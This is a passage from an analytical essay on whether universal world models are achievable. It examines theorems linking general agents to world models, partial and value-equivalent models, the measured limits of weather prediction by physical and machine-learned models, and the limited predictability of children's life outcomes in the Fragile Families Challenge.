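Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world, and possibly much harder. Agents that meet their standard are effectively limited to "solvable" domains, where it is feasible to learn the dynamics and use them to plan far ahead. In other domains, nobody can guarantee that an agent will succeed at long tasks it hasn't met before, and it will have to keep learning from experience, only as fast as it can interact with the world. This supports the sceptics, because if the theorem carried over to the real world, an AI system could not become reliably competent at long tasks in every field while its predictions in some fields stayed poor.

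The theorem probably does not carry over, because it assumes a world already described as a list of states. If the environment is a Rubik's cube, for example, a general agent is one that can produce any arrangement of the coloured squares, in any order, and the theorem implies only that it has learned how the faces turn. For the theorem to apply to a universal model, the environment would have to include everything, and then its assumptions fail. Laws, prices and slang change, so the transition function doesn't stay the same. The agent can't see other people's intentions. The proof also needs the agent to return to the same state many times and repeat the same action, but broken cups and dead people don't return to an earlier state, and an election can't be rerun from the same starting conditions.

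Richens and colleagues acknowledge part of this, writing that it isn't clear what an agent would have to learn about the hidden parts of an environment. They expect the limits on agents to be even stricter in more realistic settings. But the theorem can't settle whether a universal world model is a well-posed goal, because it assumes, as Solomonoff's does, that there is a definite process to learn.

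### Agents that are competent only in places

Requiring one failure rate to hold for every goal is also very demanding. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that no realistic agent can meet this requirement. They start from Javed and Sutton's (2024) "big-world hypothesis". As they describe it, the space of long-term goals is orders of magnitude larger than any bounded agent can explore with a feasible amount of experience, so its abilities will inevitably be uneven. They add that success at a long task often depends on a few bottleneck steps, such as logging in to a website or submitting a checkout form. An agent can complete such a task with a completely wrong model of everything the task doesn't involve.

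Their Proposition 3.1 is meant to prove that uniform guarantees are impossible. If goals can be arbitrarily deep, then for any failure rate below 1, an imperfect agent will exceed that rate on some goal. The proof has the agent repeat a task so that a small weakness compounds. Suppose an agent achieves some goal 1% less often than the best possible agent. On a goal that requires achieving the same thing 11 times in a row, it falls more than 10% short of the best agent, and after 69 repetitions it falls more than half short.

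This doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues, who fix a maximum depth before they require a failure rate. An agent with a tiny weakness can meet a demanding standard up to depth 100 and fail it at depth 10,000. The proposition also doesn't apply to a perfect agent, though one would be hard to build.

More importantly, the proposition covers only agents without memory, whose choice of action depends only on the present state and the goal. Such agents fail at goals much simpler than a long repetition. If the goal is to press the left button and later, back in the same state, to press the right one, an agent without memory presses the same button both times and always fails, whatever the size of the world. The agents in Richens and colleagues' theorem can use their whole history. For them, the argument from repetition works only if the same weakness shows up each time, which is likely if the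 agent has a fixed false belief about the world but not if it learns from its mistakes. Proposition 3.1 is therefore a good reason to be cautious about worst-case guarantees, but weak evidence that general agents are impossible.

Lu and colleagues' positive result is more useful. They drop the demand for competence everywhere and ask what follows if an agent is competent at goals that depend on a single transition. Their bets differ slightly from those of Richens and colleagues, since the agent chooses between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1 successes in n attempts. Theorem 3.2 states that, for a failure rate below one half,

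|estimated P − true P| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

Lu and colleagues call n the goal depth in their main text, but in their proof it counts attempts, and n attempts need a goal of depth 2n + 1. A goal of depth 101 therefore allows 50 attempts. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives an error of about 0.044 for 50 attempts, compared with the 0.075 that Richens and colleagues allow. Setting n = 101 gives 0.006 + 0.031, or about 0.037, which is roughly half of 0.075, but 101 attempts need a goal of depth 203.

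The second term doesn't shrink as goals get deeper, so for these values of P and δ the permitted error never falls below 0.031. The older bound keeps falling and becomes the smaller one at a depth of about 490. Lu and colleagues claim an advantage only for small failure rates and moderate depths. In their experiments, the older bound is closer to the measured error when the failure rate is 0.15 and n is 300 or more.

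### What a certificate can establish

Lu and colleagues also give an algorithm that certifies individual transitions. It records the agent's first action on each pair of bets and uses these actions to calculate a narrow interval that must contain the true probability if the agent is competent. It certifies the transition if the true probability lies in that interval, so it needs the true probability as an input. Lu and colleagues explain that only the certifying step needs this value, that a reliable estimate from a simulator, recorded data or targeted measurements can replace it, and that anyone can calculate the agent's estimate from its choices alone.

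So an evaluator can't use a certificate to learn a probability they don't already have, but can use it to check where the agent's behaviour agrees with known facts. This check tests which bet the agent chooses, not whether it can carry the bet out. Certified transitions have small errors by construction, because the interval is narrow and lies around the agent's switching point. In the experiments, their errors were much smaller than those of other transitions, but this result adds little support because the filter had already removed the large errors.

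The experiments give an idea of how patchy an agent's model can be. Lu and colleagues trained ten agents on random walks through an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With n = 100, about 29% of the transitions they tested passed at a failure rate of 0.1, and about 7% passed at a failure rate of 0.01. In a larger maze with 625 cells, they put a key and a door at certified transitions and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent took nearly the best route to fetch the key and open the door, but it often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper.

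Another of their theorems shows that, without outside measurements, someone who wrongly assumes an agent is competent at a set of goals can construct a false transition function under which its behaviour looks competent. An audit therefore needs a trusted reference. Engineers can get one for a robot's gripper by closing it a thousand times and counting how often it slips. There is no comparable way to measure the probability that two particular business partners will fall out, so this method can't audit a universal model in the parts of the world where an audit would be most valuable.

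### Modelling only the actions that work

A designer can choose in advance which parts of the world an agent should model, instead of checking afterwards which parts it has learned. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) do this with two concepts in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, a preprint that Richens co-wrote. An "intent" is the result that a robot's action is supposed to have, such as a block ending up in the gripper after the action "pick up the block". It is unrelated to inferring what a person wants. An "affordance" is a combination of a state and an action in which the actual result is close to the intended one. Picking up the block is an affordance if the robot's hand is next to it, but not if the hand is across the room, where the gripper would close on nothing. A partial model can then be limited to predicting the results of affordances.

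Some affordances hold across many tasks. A robot can nearly always pick up a block with nothing on top of it, whether it is building a tower or clearing the table. Others are rare, such as placing one block inside another, which requires a hollow block of the right size.

Khetarpal and colleagues prove a version of the theorem of Richens and colleagues for this setting. Their version allows the agent to do badly on some tasks, as long as the probability that it falls more than ζ short of the best achievable success on a randomly drawn task is below δ. If n is 101 and ζ and δ are both 0.1, their formula gives a typical error of 0.055 in the recovered probabilities, and a chance of at most about 1.4% that the error exceeds 0.155. This guarantee covers only the afforded actions. It also assumes that the agent's failures on different tasks are independent, which seems optimistic, because an agent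 with one false belief about how blocks balance will fail at many stacking tasks.

Their second theorem is about how many attempts it takes to find a plan. Suppose only one sequence of six actions solves a task, and the robot has 20 actions to choose from at each step. Trying sequences at random takes 20⁶, or 64 million, attempts on average. If only five actions are afforded and the solution uses only those, it takes 5⁶, or 15,625. But if the solution includes an action that the partial model leaves out, the search never succeeds. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore give the excluded actions a small probability and adjust it automatically. For six-step plans, this takes at most about 41 times as many attempts as the best fixed probability would. In the example, that is at most about 640,000 attempts, or 1% of the full search.

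They tested the idea on a simulated robot arm that had to move coloured blocks close to each other on a table. A large language model predicted the result of each action. In the "full model" condition, the search could try any action. In the "partial model" condition, the language model first listed the actions that were possible in the present state, and the search tried only those. The researchers allowed just four simulations per search. The results for three blocks, averaged over four runs, were:

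| Condition | Simulations before finding a reward | Steps to finish the task | Calls to the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | more than 4 | more than 10 | 40 |
| Partial model | 2.75 | 5 | 43.25 |
| Partial model with a perfect list of affordances | 2.5 | 2 | 15.75 |

The full model never found a reward within its budget and never finished the task. The partial model did both with fewer simulations and steps, but it needed slightly more calls to the language model. When the robot acted in the test environment with five blocks, the average reward was 1.56 for the partial model and 0.79 for the full one. With seven blocks, the averages were 0.21 and −0.84, but the partial model's results varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 0.62) that its positive average means little. Khetarpal and colleagues also report that a wrong list of affordances led to catastrophic failures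 even when they replaced the language model with a perfect simulator.

These results support a narrower claim than the paper's contrast between full and partial world models suggests. The same language model made the predictions in both conditions, and neither condition involved a model of the whole world. The improvement came from leaving impossible actions out of a very short search. The partial model also got its list of possible actions from a language model trained on text about nearly everything. A broad system with uneven accuracy may therefore be a convenient source of narrow models that are good enough for particular jobs.

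### How the list of tasks decides what a model needs

Affordances reduce the number of actions a model covers. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) ask more generally when the differences between two models matter for planning.

Planning programs often give each state a value, the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards. To evaluate a policy (a way of behaving), the program repeats a calculation called a Bellman update. This replaces each state's value with the expected immediate reward plus the average value of the next state, slightly discounted because it comes later. The model's transition probabilities affect the calculation only through these averages. If two models give the same updates for a particular set of policies and value functions, a planner that uses only those policies and functions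 will get the same results from either model. Grimm and colleagues call such models "value equivalent".

In the cup example from the start, a push left the cup upright nearer the edge with a probability of 0.90, on its side with 0.07, and where it was with 0.03. Suppose a value function gives one point if the cup ends up upright nearer the edge and zero otherwise. A false model with probabilities of 0.90, 0 and 0.10 gives the same average as the true one, 0.90, although it leaves out spills. A second value function that gives one point if the cup ends up on its side rules out the false model, which gives an average of 0 where the true model gives 0.07. Since the three probabilities must add up to one, only the true model gives the right average for both value functions.

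Grimm and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Adding policies or value functions to the list never allows additional models, and when the list is rich enough, only the true model is left. They also calculate how many policies and value functions this takes. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the transition function has 1,900 numbers that can vary freely. Five sufficiently different policies and ten sufficiently different value functions leave at most 1,000 of them free, and 20 value functions leave none. A short list of tasks is therefore enough to require a complete model of a world this small. But the number of value functions needed grows with the number of states, so a practical list for a city or an economy would leave an enormous amount undetermined.

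In practice a computer can represent only some models, and the true one may not be among them. If a designer then demands equivalence for all policies and all value functions, no available model qualifies, so the problem has no solution in Hadamard's sense. An available model may still qualify for a shorter list of policies and value functions. Ordinary training chooses the model that makes the recorded transitions most probable, and Grimm and colleagues prove that this can produce a model that is wrong for the shorter list even when another available model is exactly right for it. The follow-up paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), explains that classical methods ignore how people will use the model and so may model irrelevant parts of the environment. Grimm and colleagues think their principle helps explain the success of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind.

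A model can also cover every task without representing the whole world if the agent's contact with the world is limited. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, study simulated worlds in which developers could test an AI agent before releasing it. They point out that simulating the whole planet down to its quantum physics would be useless for testing a simple robot, since the robot can't reach most of the planet or detect quantum effects. A simulation only has to correctly reproduce how the agent's possible sequences of actions affect the outcomes it experiences. If it does, the agent can't distinguish it from the full world, however intelligent the agent is.

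Rosas and colleagues merge states that behave alike, which shrinks the model without changing anything the agent could notice. Two states can be merged if each action has the same probabilities in both of producing each outcome and of leading to each merged group of states. For a robot vacuum cleaner, a world in which the upstairs neighbour is reading and one in which she is asleep can count as a single state, unless the difference affects the robot, for example because her footsteps shake dust from the ceiling.

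The method also works when part of the world is hidden, a case the theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't cover. If the model may use only what the agent has done and experienced so far, there is a single smallest version, apart from the names of its states. It treats two histories as different only if they lead to different predictions. Rosas and colleagues show how to make some models even smaller by allowing negative "probabilities", but nobody can run the resulting model to produce an ordinary sequence of states, and its contents are very hard to interpret. Developers therefore have to choose between a smaller model and one that is easier to interpret, even after they have settled which agent the model is for.

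How much this method saves depends on the agent. A robot vacuum cleaner encounters floors, walls and chair legs. A chatbot acts by replying, and the outcomes are what people write back. Those responses can depend on almost anything people know, want or have recently experienced, so a model that covers every task would have to include a large part of social life.

The fourth reading of a universal world model requires only that it be sufficient for stated tasks, so the list of tasks determines which models qualify. Worden's guard has to block every harmful output, but nobody has finished listing the kinds of harm, and each addition may rule out models that were good enough before. If the guard's computer can't represent the true model, the additions will eventually rule out every model it can represent, and its designers will have to decide which harms it may mispredict.

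## Measured limits of prediction in physical systems

Weather forecasting gives the best measurements of how far ahead anyone can predict a physical system. Physicists know the equations that govern air, instruments record the atmosphere around the world, and forecasters find out within days whether they were right. Because air has no intentions to infer, poor data about people can't explain any limits that a universal world model meets in forecasting the weather.

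### Errors that keep doubling

The atmosphere is chaotic, so two nearly identical starting states lead to increasingly different weather. Suppose errors double every two days and a forecast becomes useless once its error has grown 100-fold. That takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, doublings, so the forecast lasts about 13 days. If meteorologists measure the starting state ten times more accurately, the error can grow 1,000-fold before the forecast fails, which takes about 20 days. Each tenfold improvement in accuracy therefore adds less than seven days.

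Real doubling times depend on the model and the size of the error. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the idea of a two-week limit to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues. Errors in their early computer model doubled every five days. In current models, errors as large as those in today's forecasts double in about a day. Whatever the doubling time, chaos of this simple kind makes each extra day of forecast harder to gain than the last, but it sets no final predictability limit (the time beyond which a forecast is no better than the long-run average).

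### Lorenz's argument for a finite limit

In 1969 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that small errors do more damage to forecasts of the real atmosphere. The atmosphere contains motions of every size, from gusts to waves in the jet stream, and the small ones change faster. An error in a small eddy soon ruins the forecast of that eddy, then of larger and larger eddies around it.

A sum with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from features 2,500 km wide to features 5,000 km wide, and each smaller step (from 1,250 to 2,500 km, from 625 to 1,250 km, and so on) takes 63% as long as the step above it. The time an error needs to climb all the way up from an infinitely small eddy is

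5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

There are infinitely many steps, but they take a finite time in total. Perfect data on everything wider than about 20 km would allow forecasts 13.2 days ahead. Adding perfect data on nearly all the smaller eddies would extend that by only about eight hours. The 63% figure applies to turbulence at scales below a few hundred kilometres. Steps between larger weather systems take more nearly equal times, but there are only a few, so the total is still finite.

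Selz and Craig (2026) explain in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* how later simulations showed the physical process behind this error growth. Tiny errors grow extremely fast where moist air rises and forms clouds, and they completely scramble the pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours. Waves and outflowing air then spread the errors, which grow into differences between whole weather systems. Meteorologists often reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this process, because ordinary sensitivity to the starting state doesn't imply a finite limit on how far ahead the weather can be predicted.

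The length of the limit is less certain than its existence in these simulations. Lorenz's 1969 model left out friction and the temperature contrasts that feed large storms, a criticism he later acknowledged, according to Vonich and Hakim. They cite more realistic simulations in which the limit is about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Today's forecasts start with errors too large for the butterfly effect to matter much. Selz and Craig estimate that it would dominate once starting errors fell to about a tenth of their present size.

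### Whether learned weather models reproduce the limit

Since 2022, neural networks trained on past weather have matched or beaten conventional models that solve the equations of physics. *GraphCast* (2022) introduced a network that predicts hundreds of weather variables worldwide, ten days ahead, in under a minute. The network beat the most accurate conventional single forecasts on 90% of 1,380 measures. These results show how well a model can learn one domain, but good forecasts don't guarantee that a network has learned how errors grow.

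*Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) compares Pangu-Weather, a neural network trained on 39 years of reconstructed global weather, with ICON, a conventional model. Both models started from the weather of 26 June 2021, when there were many thunderstorms over North America. Selz and Craig made several copies of this starting state that differed by about as much as forecasters' real uncertainty, and a second set whose differences were a thousand times smaller. They then measured how much the winds in the copies diverged over three days.

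With realistic errors, the two models behaved similarly, although the spread in Pangu was about half that in ICON by the end. With tiny errors, ICON's most detailed version, which has a grid spacing of 2.5 km, showed the expected burst of growth. In Pangu, the variance between the winds grew only about threefold in three days and ended up five orders of magnitude below ICON's. Because variance is a squared quantity, the wind differences themselves were about 300 times smaller than ICON's. Pangu's errors grew at almost the same rate whatever their size, as in the simple doubling example. If the real atmosphere behaved this way, sufficiently good measurements could extend weather forecasts without limit.

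Selz and Craig didn't find this surprising. Observing the butterfly effect directly would require making a tiny change to an exact copy of the Earth and watching what happened. Records of past weather contain errors much larger than that change, so the data used to train a network contain no examples of how tiny errors grow. Their benchmark has a related weakness, since ICON is also a model and the comparison used only one starting date. The result clearly conflicts with the best available physics, but observations of the real atmosphere can't resolve the conflict.

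In their 2026 follow-up, Selz and Craig ran six learned models from the same date and checked for six signs of the butterfly effect. Pangu and the much larger Aurora showed no fast initial error growth. GraphCast and GenCast did, but the growth came from numerical noise spread across the globe instead of starting where it was raining. In FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, the fast growth vanished when the researchers moved the calculation from a graphics processor to an ordinary one, so it was an artifact of the computation. Selz and Craig suspect that the training data caused these failures, since the models' size and design made little difference.

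Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, tested that suspicion in an artificial atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks given every variable at every time step did show rapid, butterfly-like error growth, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. The researchers conclude that coarse data explain both the accuracy of learned weather models and their lack of a butterfly effect. A network can learn the average influence of small storms on large weather systems without tracking individual storms, so it avoids the errors each storm would introduce.

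Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Pangu, which consists of four networks that step forward by 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. The 24-hour network stayed skilful for 9.3 days. The hourly network stayed skilful for only 2.0 days, but tiny errors grew in it in a way much more like ICON. This test is less convincing than the first because a ten-day forecast takes 10 steps with the 24-hour network and 240 with the hourly one, so part of the loss of skill may come from error accumulating at each step. The researchers don't claim that the hourly network has the real butterfly effect.

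They also trained networks to run the weather backwards. One network forecast 9.1 days ahead with useful skill, and its backward counterpart reached 6.5 days into the past. The physical equations can't do this because reversed friction makes small errors grow explosively. The networks therefore learned a smoother and more reversible atmosphere than the real one.

Newer models produce a range of possible forecasts instead of a single one. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, ran 50 forecasts with each of four such models, again from 26 June 2021. Uncertainty spread from small to large scales in all four, and it grew realistically at scales of thousands of kilometres. They report that the models struggle with the fast early growth of small errors, but at scales of about 400 km only NeuralGCM started with errors small enough to test this,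 and those errors did not grow. The other three models started with about as much uncertainty as those scales can hold.

### Skill beyond two weeks, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim's 2025 study seems to contradict the two-week limit. They ran GraphCast from 732 starting times in 2020 and compared the forecasts with the actual weather. They then repeatedly calculated and applied changes to each starting state to reduce the error. At ten days, the squared error fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. In 61 cases fitted to 32 days of weather, the forecasts kept useful skill for 27.5 days. A forecast from an altered starting state was about as accurate on day 15 as an ordinary one on day 5.

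Nobody could have made these forecasts in advance, because choosing the starting state required knowing the weather of the following weeks. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and claim only that such starting states exist. They take the existence of these states as a sign that the large-scale atmosphere is predictable for at least a month, and that small-scale errors may affect it only weakly.

The existence of a starting state that reproduces a series of events does not show that the events could have been predicted. For example, take a number between 0 and 1. At each step, write down "heads" if it is at least one half and "tails" if it is less, then double it and drop the whole-number part. Any error in the starting number doubles at each step. The record of heads and tails is the starting number's binary digits, so for any 30 tosses of a real coin, some starting number reproduces all of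 them, even though coins are not predictable 30 tosses ahead.

GraphCast can't reproduce arbitrary weather in this way, because its starting state contains only about 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather it had to match. The alterations were also about as large as ordinary measurement errors, and on average they strengthened the circulation in the tropics, which makes physical sense. However, when the researchers fed the altered states to Pangu, the error on day four fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Much of the improvement apparently came from alterations that cancelled out GraphCast's own errors.

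The forecasts fitted to only 14 days also beat the ordinary ones until about day 30. The fit can explain some of the lead after day 14, because it had brought the model close to the true weather on that day, and an ordinary forecast issued then would also have had some skill for part of the next two weeks.

In a later paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, again with hindsight. Over 36 starting dates, changing only the starting state reduced the ten-day error by 79%, changing only the model reduced it by 76%, and changing both reduced it by 80%. Adjusting the model separately for each day of the forecast reduced it by 87%. The first three adjustments worked almost equally well, so the question of how much error came from the starting state and how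 much from the model has, in the terms used earlier, many equally good answers.

Vonich and Hakim made some progress by accepting a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu's forecast. The accepted changes alone reduced GraphCast's error by 31% and Pangu's by 21%, compared with 79% and 14% without this rule. An improvement in both models is better evidence of a real correction than an improvement in one, though both might share a mistake. Vonich and Hakim now write that overfitting casts doubt on their earlier reading of the 30-day result. That result is now only weak evidence against a limit of two to three weeks.

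### How wide one physical model can be

Aurora is a good example of how broad a domain model can become. It has 1.3 billion parameters, five times as many as Pangu. Bodnar and colleagues, who presented it in 2025, trained it on forecasts, climate simulations and reconstructions of past weather. They then tuned and released separate versions for weather, air pollution and ocean waves.

This modestly supports the idea that data from one field can help in another. But these fields are closely related, since wind raises the waves and carries the pollution. Despite its breadth, Aurora also didn't reproduce the butterfly effect in Selz and Craig's tests. And pollution forecasts already involve more than physics, because the amount of exhaust in the air depends on how many people decide to drive.

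### Why a model of molecules doesn't replace a model of storms

In his 1972 essay *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that all matter obeys the same basic laws, but argued that knowing those laws does not enable anyone to reconstruct the behaviour of large collections of particles. New regularities appear at each level of size and complexity, and finding them takes research as fundamental as any other. By this argument, even a perfect model of molecules would not make a model of storms unnecessary, although everything in a storm consists of molecules.

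Nobody could predict a storm by tracking air molecules, because a single cubic centimetre of air holds more than 10¹⁹ of them, too many to measure their positions or compute their collisions. Even with a list of their future positions, a forecaster would still need a definition of "storm" in terms of those positions. The gas law, PV = nRT, predicts pressure from temperature, volume and the amount of gas, without needing the position of each molecule. It works because countless arrangements of molecules give practically the same pressure.

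The average conditions in a region don't determine how much water its storms carry upwards. A climate model divides the air into boxes, often tens of kilometres wide, and stores one average value of each quantity per box. Suppose half the air in a box rises at 2 metres per second and carries 12 grams of water vapour per kilogram, while the other half sinks at the same speed and carries 8 grams. The average vertical speed is zero, so a model that multiplies the averages calculates that no water moves upwards. The correct average is (2 × 12 − 2 × 8) / 2 = 4 units upwards. If the sinking air were the moister half, the result would be 4 units downwards, even though the box would have the same averages.

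The averages therefore don't contain enough information to predict even their own future. Modellers fill the gap with approximate formulas, called parameterisations, for clouds, turbulence and other processes smaller than the grid boxes. Learned models such as GraphCast absorb similar corrections from their training data, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the models' accuracy to this. They also point out that a model can, in principle, make up for some of the missing detail by using earlier states and adding random variation. A good high-level model of the weather is thus possible, but it has to include some uncertainty from the small-scale detail it leaves out.

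### LeCun's case for dropping detail

Yann LeCun of AMI Labs thinks models should deliberately discard detail. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he says a model can't predict every pixel of a video because most of the detail isn't determined by anything the model has seen. A text model can give a probability for each possible next word, but nobody knows how to represent a useful probability distribution over all possible video frames.

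LeCun's alternative trains two networks together. An encoder turns each observation into an abstract state, and a predictor forecasts the next abstract state from the present one. The encoder should keep as much information as possible but drop whatever the predictor can't predict. Without a safeguard, training would produce a useless encoder that gives the same output for every observation, so that the predictor is always right. LeCun's favourite comparison is the gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature without tracking individual molecules. He also remarks that quantum field theory could in principle describe a conversation, but psychology is more practical.

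This is a strong reply to the claim that chaos or the number of molecules rules out useful world models. It is less clear who decides which details are irrelevant when nobody has listed the model's uses. The training rule settles part of this by keeping what is predictable, but unpredictable details can be important. For example, a model might reliably predict thunderstorms somewhere in a mountain range tomorrow evening, but not which valley they will hit. An electricity company that serves the whole range can ignore the valley, but a campsite beside a stream needs a probability for its own valley, which can't be calculated from a state that has dropped the location.

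Existing weather models already reflect choices about what to represent. Pangu doesn't compute rainfall, so users can't forecast floods directly from its output. It also smooths away much of the wind energy at scales below about 500 km, which barely affects its average error but matters to someone worried about violent gusts. Running many detailed forecasts avoids some of these limits, because each run includes particular storms in particular valleys and users can decide afterwards what to count. But the runs still contain only the variables that somebody chose to include.

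LeCun proposes a hierarchy in which lower levels make detailed short-term predictions and higher levels make vaguer long-term ones. That would leave more detail available for unforeseen uses. But he adds, "Deciding which level to use for each problem is a different story." Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, likewise holds that a model should capture the properties relevant to its purpose, and that different models may work at different levels of abstraction. A universal model is supposed to serve purposes that nobody has stated yet, so its designers can't use this advice to decide what to leave out. They can keep many levels and many variables, but whenever they omit something, they are guessing that users won't need it.

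### Stability and probability forecasts

Simple chaos satisfies Hadamard's condition that small changes in the data should make only small changes in the solution, because for any chosen day, a small enough starting error keeps the forecast error small. If Lorenz was right about the many scales of motion, the condition fails for detailed weather beyond a few weeks, because nothing short of perfect starting data would help. In real air, friction smooths out the smallest eddies, so the failure may be practical rather than strictly mathematical. Either way, a model can't predict the world's future exactly, even for a system with no people in it.

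The answer to "how likely is rain, given what we know?" is much more stable. Suppose a forecaster runs a model from 50 slightly different starting states, all consistent with the measurements, and it rains in 30 of the runs on day ten, giving a forecast of 60%. If she changes all the starting states a little, many runs will end with different weather, but it will still rain in about 30 of them. With only 50 runs, chance alone typically shifts the figure by about seven percentage points. Further ahead, the percentage approaches the long-run average for the season. The coin-like number behaves the same way. Someone who knows its first ten binary digits can predict ten outcomes, and should give the eleventh a probability of one half even if the tenth digit was wrong.

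A well-defined probability can still be hard to calculate correctly. A forecast of a 60% chance of rain depends on a good estimate of the measurement errors and on a model in which errors grow at the right rate. Pangu's forecasts spread too little even when they start from realistic errors, so its probabilities would tend to be overconfident. Forecasters can detect this by collecting all the days on which a model gave rain a 60% chance and counting how often it rained. They get a new case every day at thousands of places.

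## Measured limits of prediction in society

Social scientists can check their predictions far less often than weather forecasters can, because they must wait years to learn how a child's life turns out and can't observe the same life twice. The best measurement of how well anyone can predict individual lives comes from the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 contest. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results.

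### Predicting how children's lives turn out

The contest used data from a study that has followed thousands of children from large US cities since their birth around 2000. Researchers interviewed parents, carers, teachers and the children, tested the children's vocabulary and visited their homes. When the contest opened, the team had collected but not yet released the data from age 15. Contestants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine. They also received six outcomes at age 15 for half the families and had to predict them for the rest. The outcomes were the child's school grades and "grit" (perseverance), the household's material hardship, whether the household was evicted, whether the main carer lost a job, and whether that carer took part in job training.

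In the end, 160 teams submitted valid predictions, many of them using machine learning. The organisers scored them on families whose outcomes no contestant had seen:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always predicting the average)

An R² score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a score of 0 means the model did no better than predicting the average for every family. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because R² is calculated from squared errors, the typical error falls by a smaller proportion than the score. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is still √0.8, or 89%, of the error from predicting the average, and with an R² of 0.05, it is 97%.

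A simple benchmark used four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age nine. It did almost as well as the best submissions and better than many of the others, so the other 12,938 variables added very little.

Poor technique is unlikely to explain the errors. The teams used very different methods, yet for every outcome even the two most divergent submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth. The size of the error depended mainly on which family was being predicted and hardly at all on the method. Salganik and colleagues tested six outcomes in one study, and they caution that predictability may differ for other outcomes, data and social groups.

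The low scores for yes-or-no outcomes need careful reading, though. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, which reanalyses the contest, points out that R² values are hard to compare between outcomes that differ in frequency. In the training data, 21% of carers had lost a job but only 6% of households had been evicted. Suppose half of all families have a 2% risk of eviction and the other half have a 10% risk, and a model knows exactly which family is in which half. Its R² would be 0.0016/0.0564, or about 0.03, even though its probabilities would be correct and useful to a housing charity. A low R² therefore shows that nobody could tell which families would lose their homes, but it doesn't show that a better model could have.

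### Missing information and too few cases

*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's expected squared error into two parts. "Irreducible error" is the variation in outcomes among people who look identical in the data. "Learning error" is the squared distance between the model's prediction and the true average outcome for those people.

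In the earlier example of the woman and the cup, a model given only the cup's position can predict only a 40% chance that she takes it. Its irreducible error is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If the data also include her intention, the outcome is certain half the time and has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 the other half, so the irreducible error falls to 0.08. The name "irreducible" is slightly misleading, because better measurements can reduce this error even though a better algorithm with the same data cannot.

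To find the sources of error, the researchers interviewed 40 families from the study, including many whose children had done much better or worse than the contest's best algorithm predicted. One girl, Bella, had a stable childhood, but after the researchers had collected the last data used for prediction, her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella dropped out of school. A boy named Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. During the term those grades covered, he attended online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His mother then ordered him back upstairs, and his grades recovered. Lola reported 3.75, above her predicted 3.04, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning and her grandparents had helped her get into a better school. The survey had not covered this kind of support network.

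Hennessey's case is different because the survey included a question about the cause. At nine, she chose "not very close", the lowest of four options, to describe her relationship with her mother. In the interview, she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. In the data, she looked the same as any child with a somewhat distant mother.

More families would reduce the learning error but leave the irreducible error unchanged. More variables would reduce the irreducible error, but they could increase the learning error, because the number of possible combinations grows so fast. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two values, there would be 2^12,942 combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. If an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed only pairs of them to interact, the model would still have 500,500 quantities to estimate,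 and the contest supplied grades for only 2,121 children. Adding variables also could not remove all of the irreducible error, because nothing anyone could have recorded about Charles at nine would have revealed which room he would study in at 15.

Lundberg and colleagues don't estimate how large the two parts are, so their work doesn't show how much of the contest's error more data would remove. *As good as it gets?* offers a method for estimating the lowest error that any algorithm could achieve on a given dataset. If two children have identical data and grade averages of 2.0 and 3.0, any algorithm must predict the same grade for both, so its average error on them is at least 0.5. With thousands of variables, no two children have identical data, so the method assumes that an algorithm will give similar predictions for people whose data are close. Its estimate therefore depends partly on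 what counts as close.

Other kinds of data may predict outcomes better than surveys do. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used essays by people born in Britain in 1958, and reports predictions close to or better than those from genetic data or expert assessment. It also says that the results may not apply to today's pupils and don't explain what connects the essays to the outcomes. An essay is a sample of someone's ability with words, so predicting cognitive ability from it partly measures ability the writer already has. Company and government records cover many more people than surveys, but Lundberg and colleagues note that the information in them may be less useful, and consider it an open question how well such records can predict people's lives.

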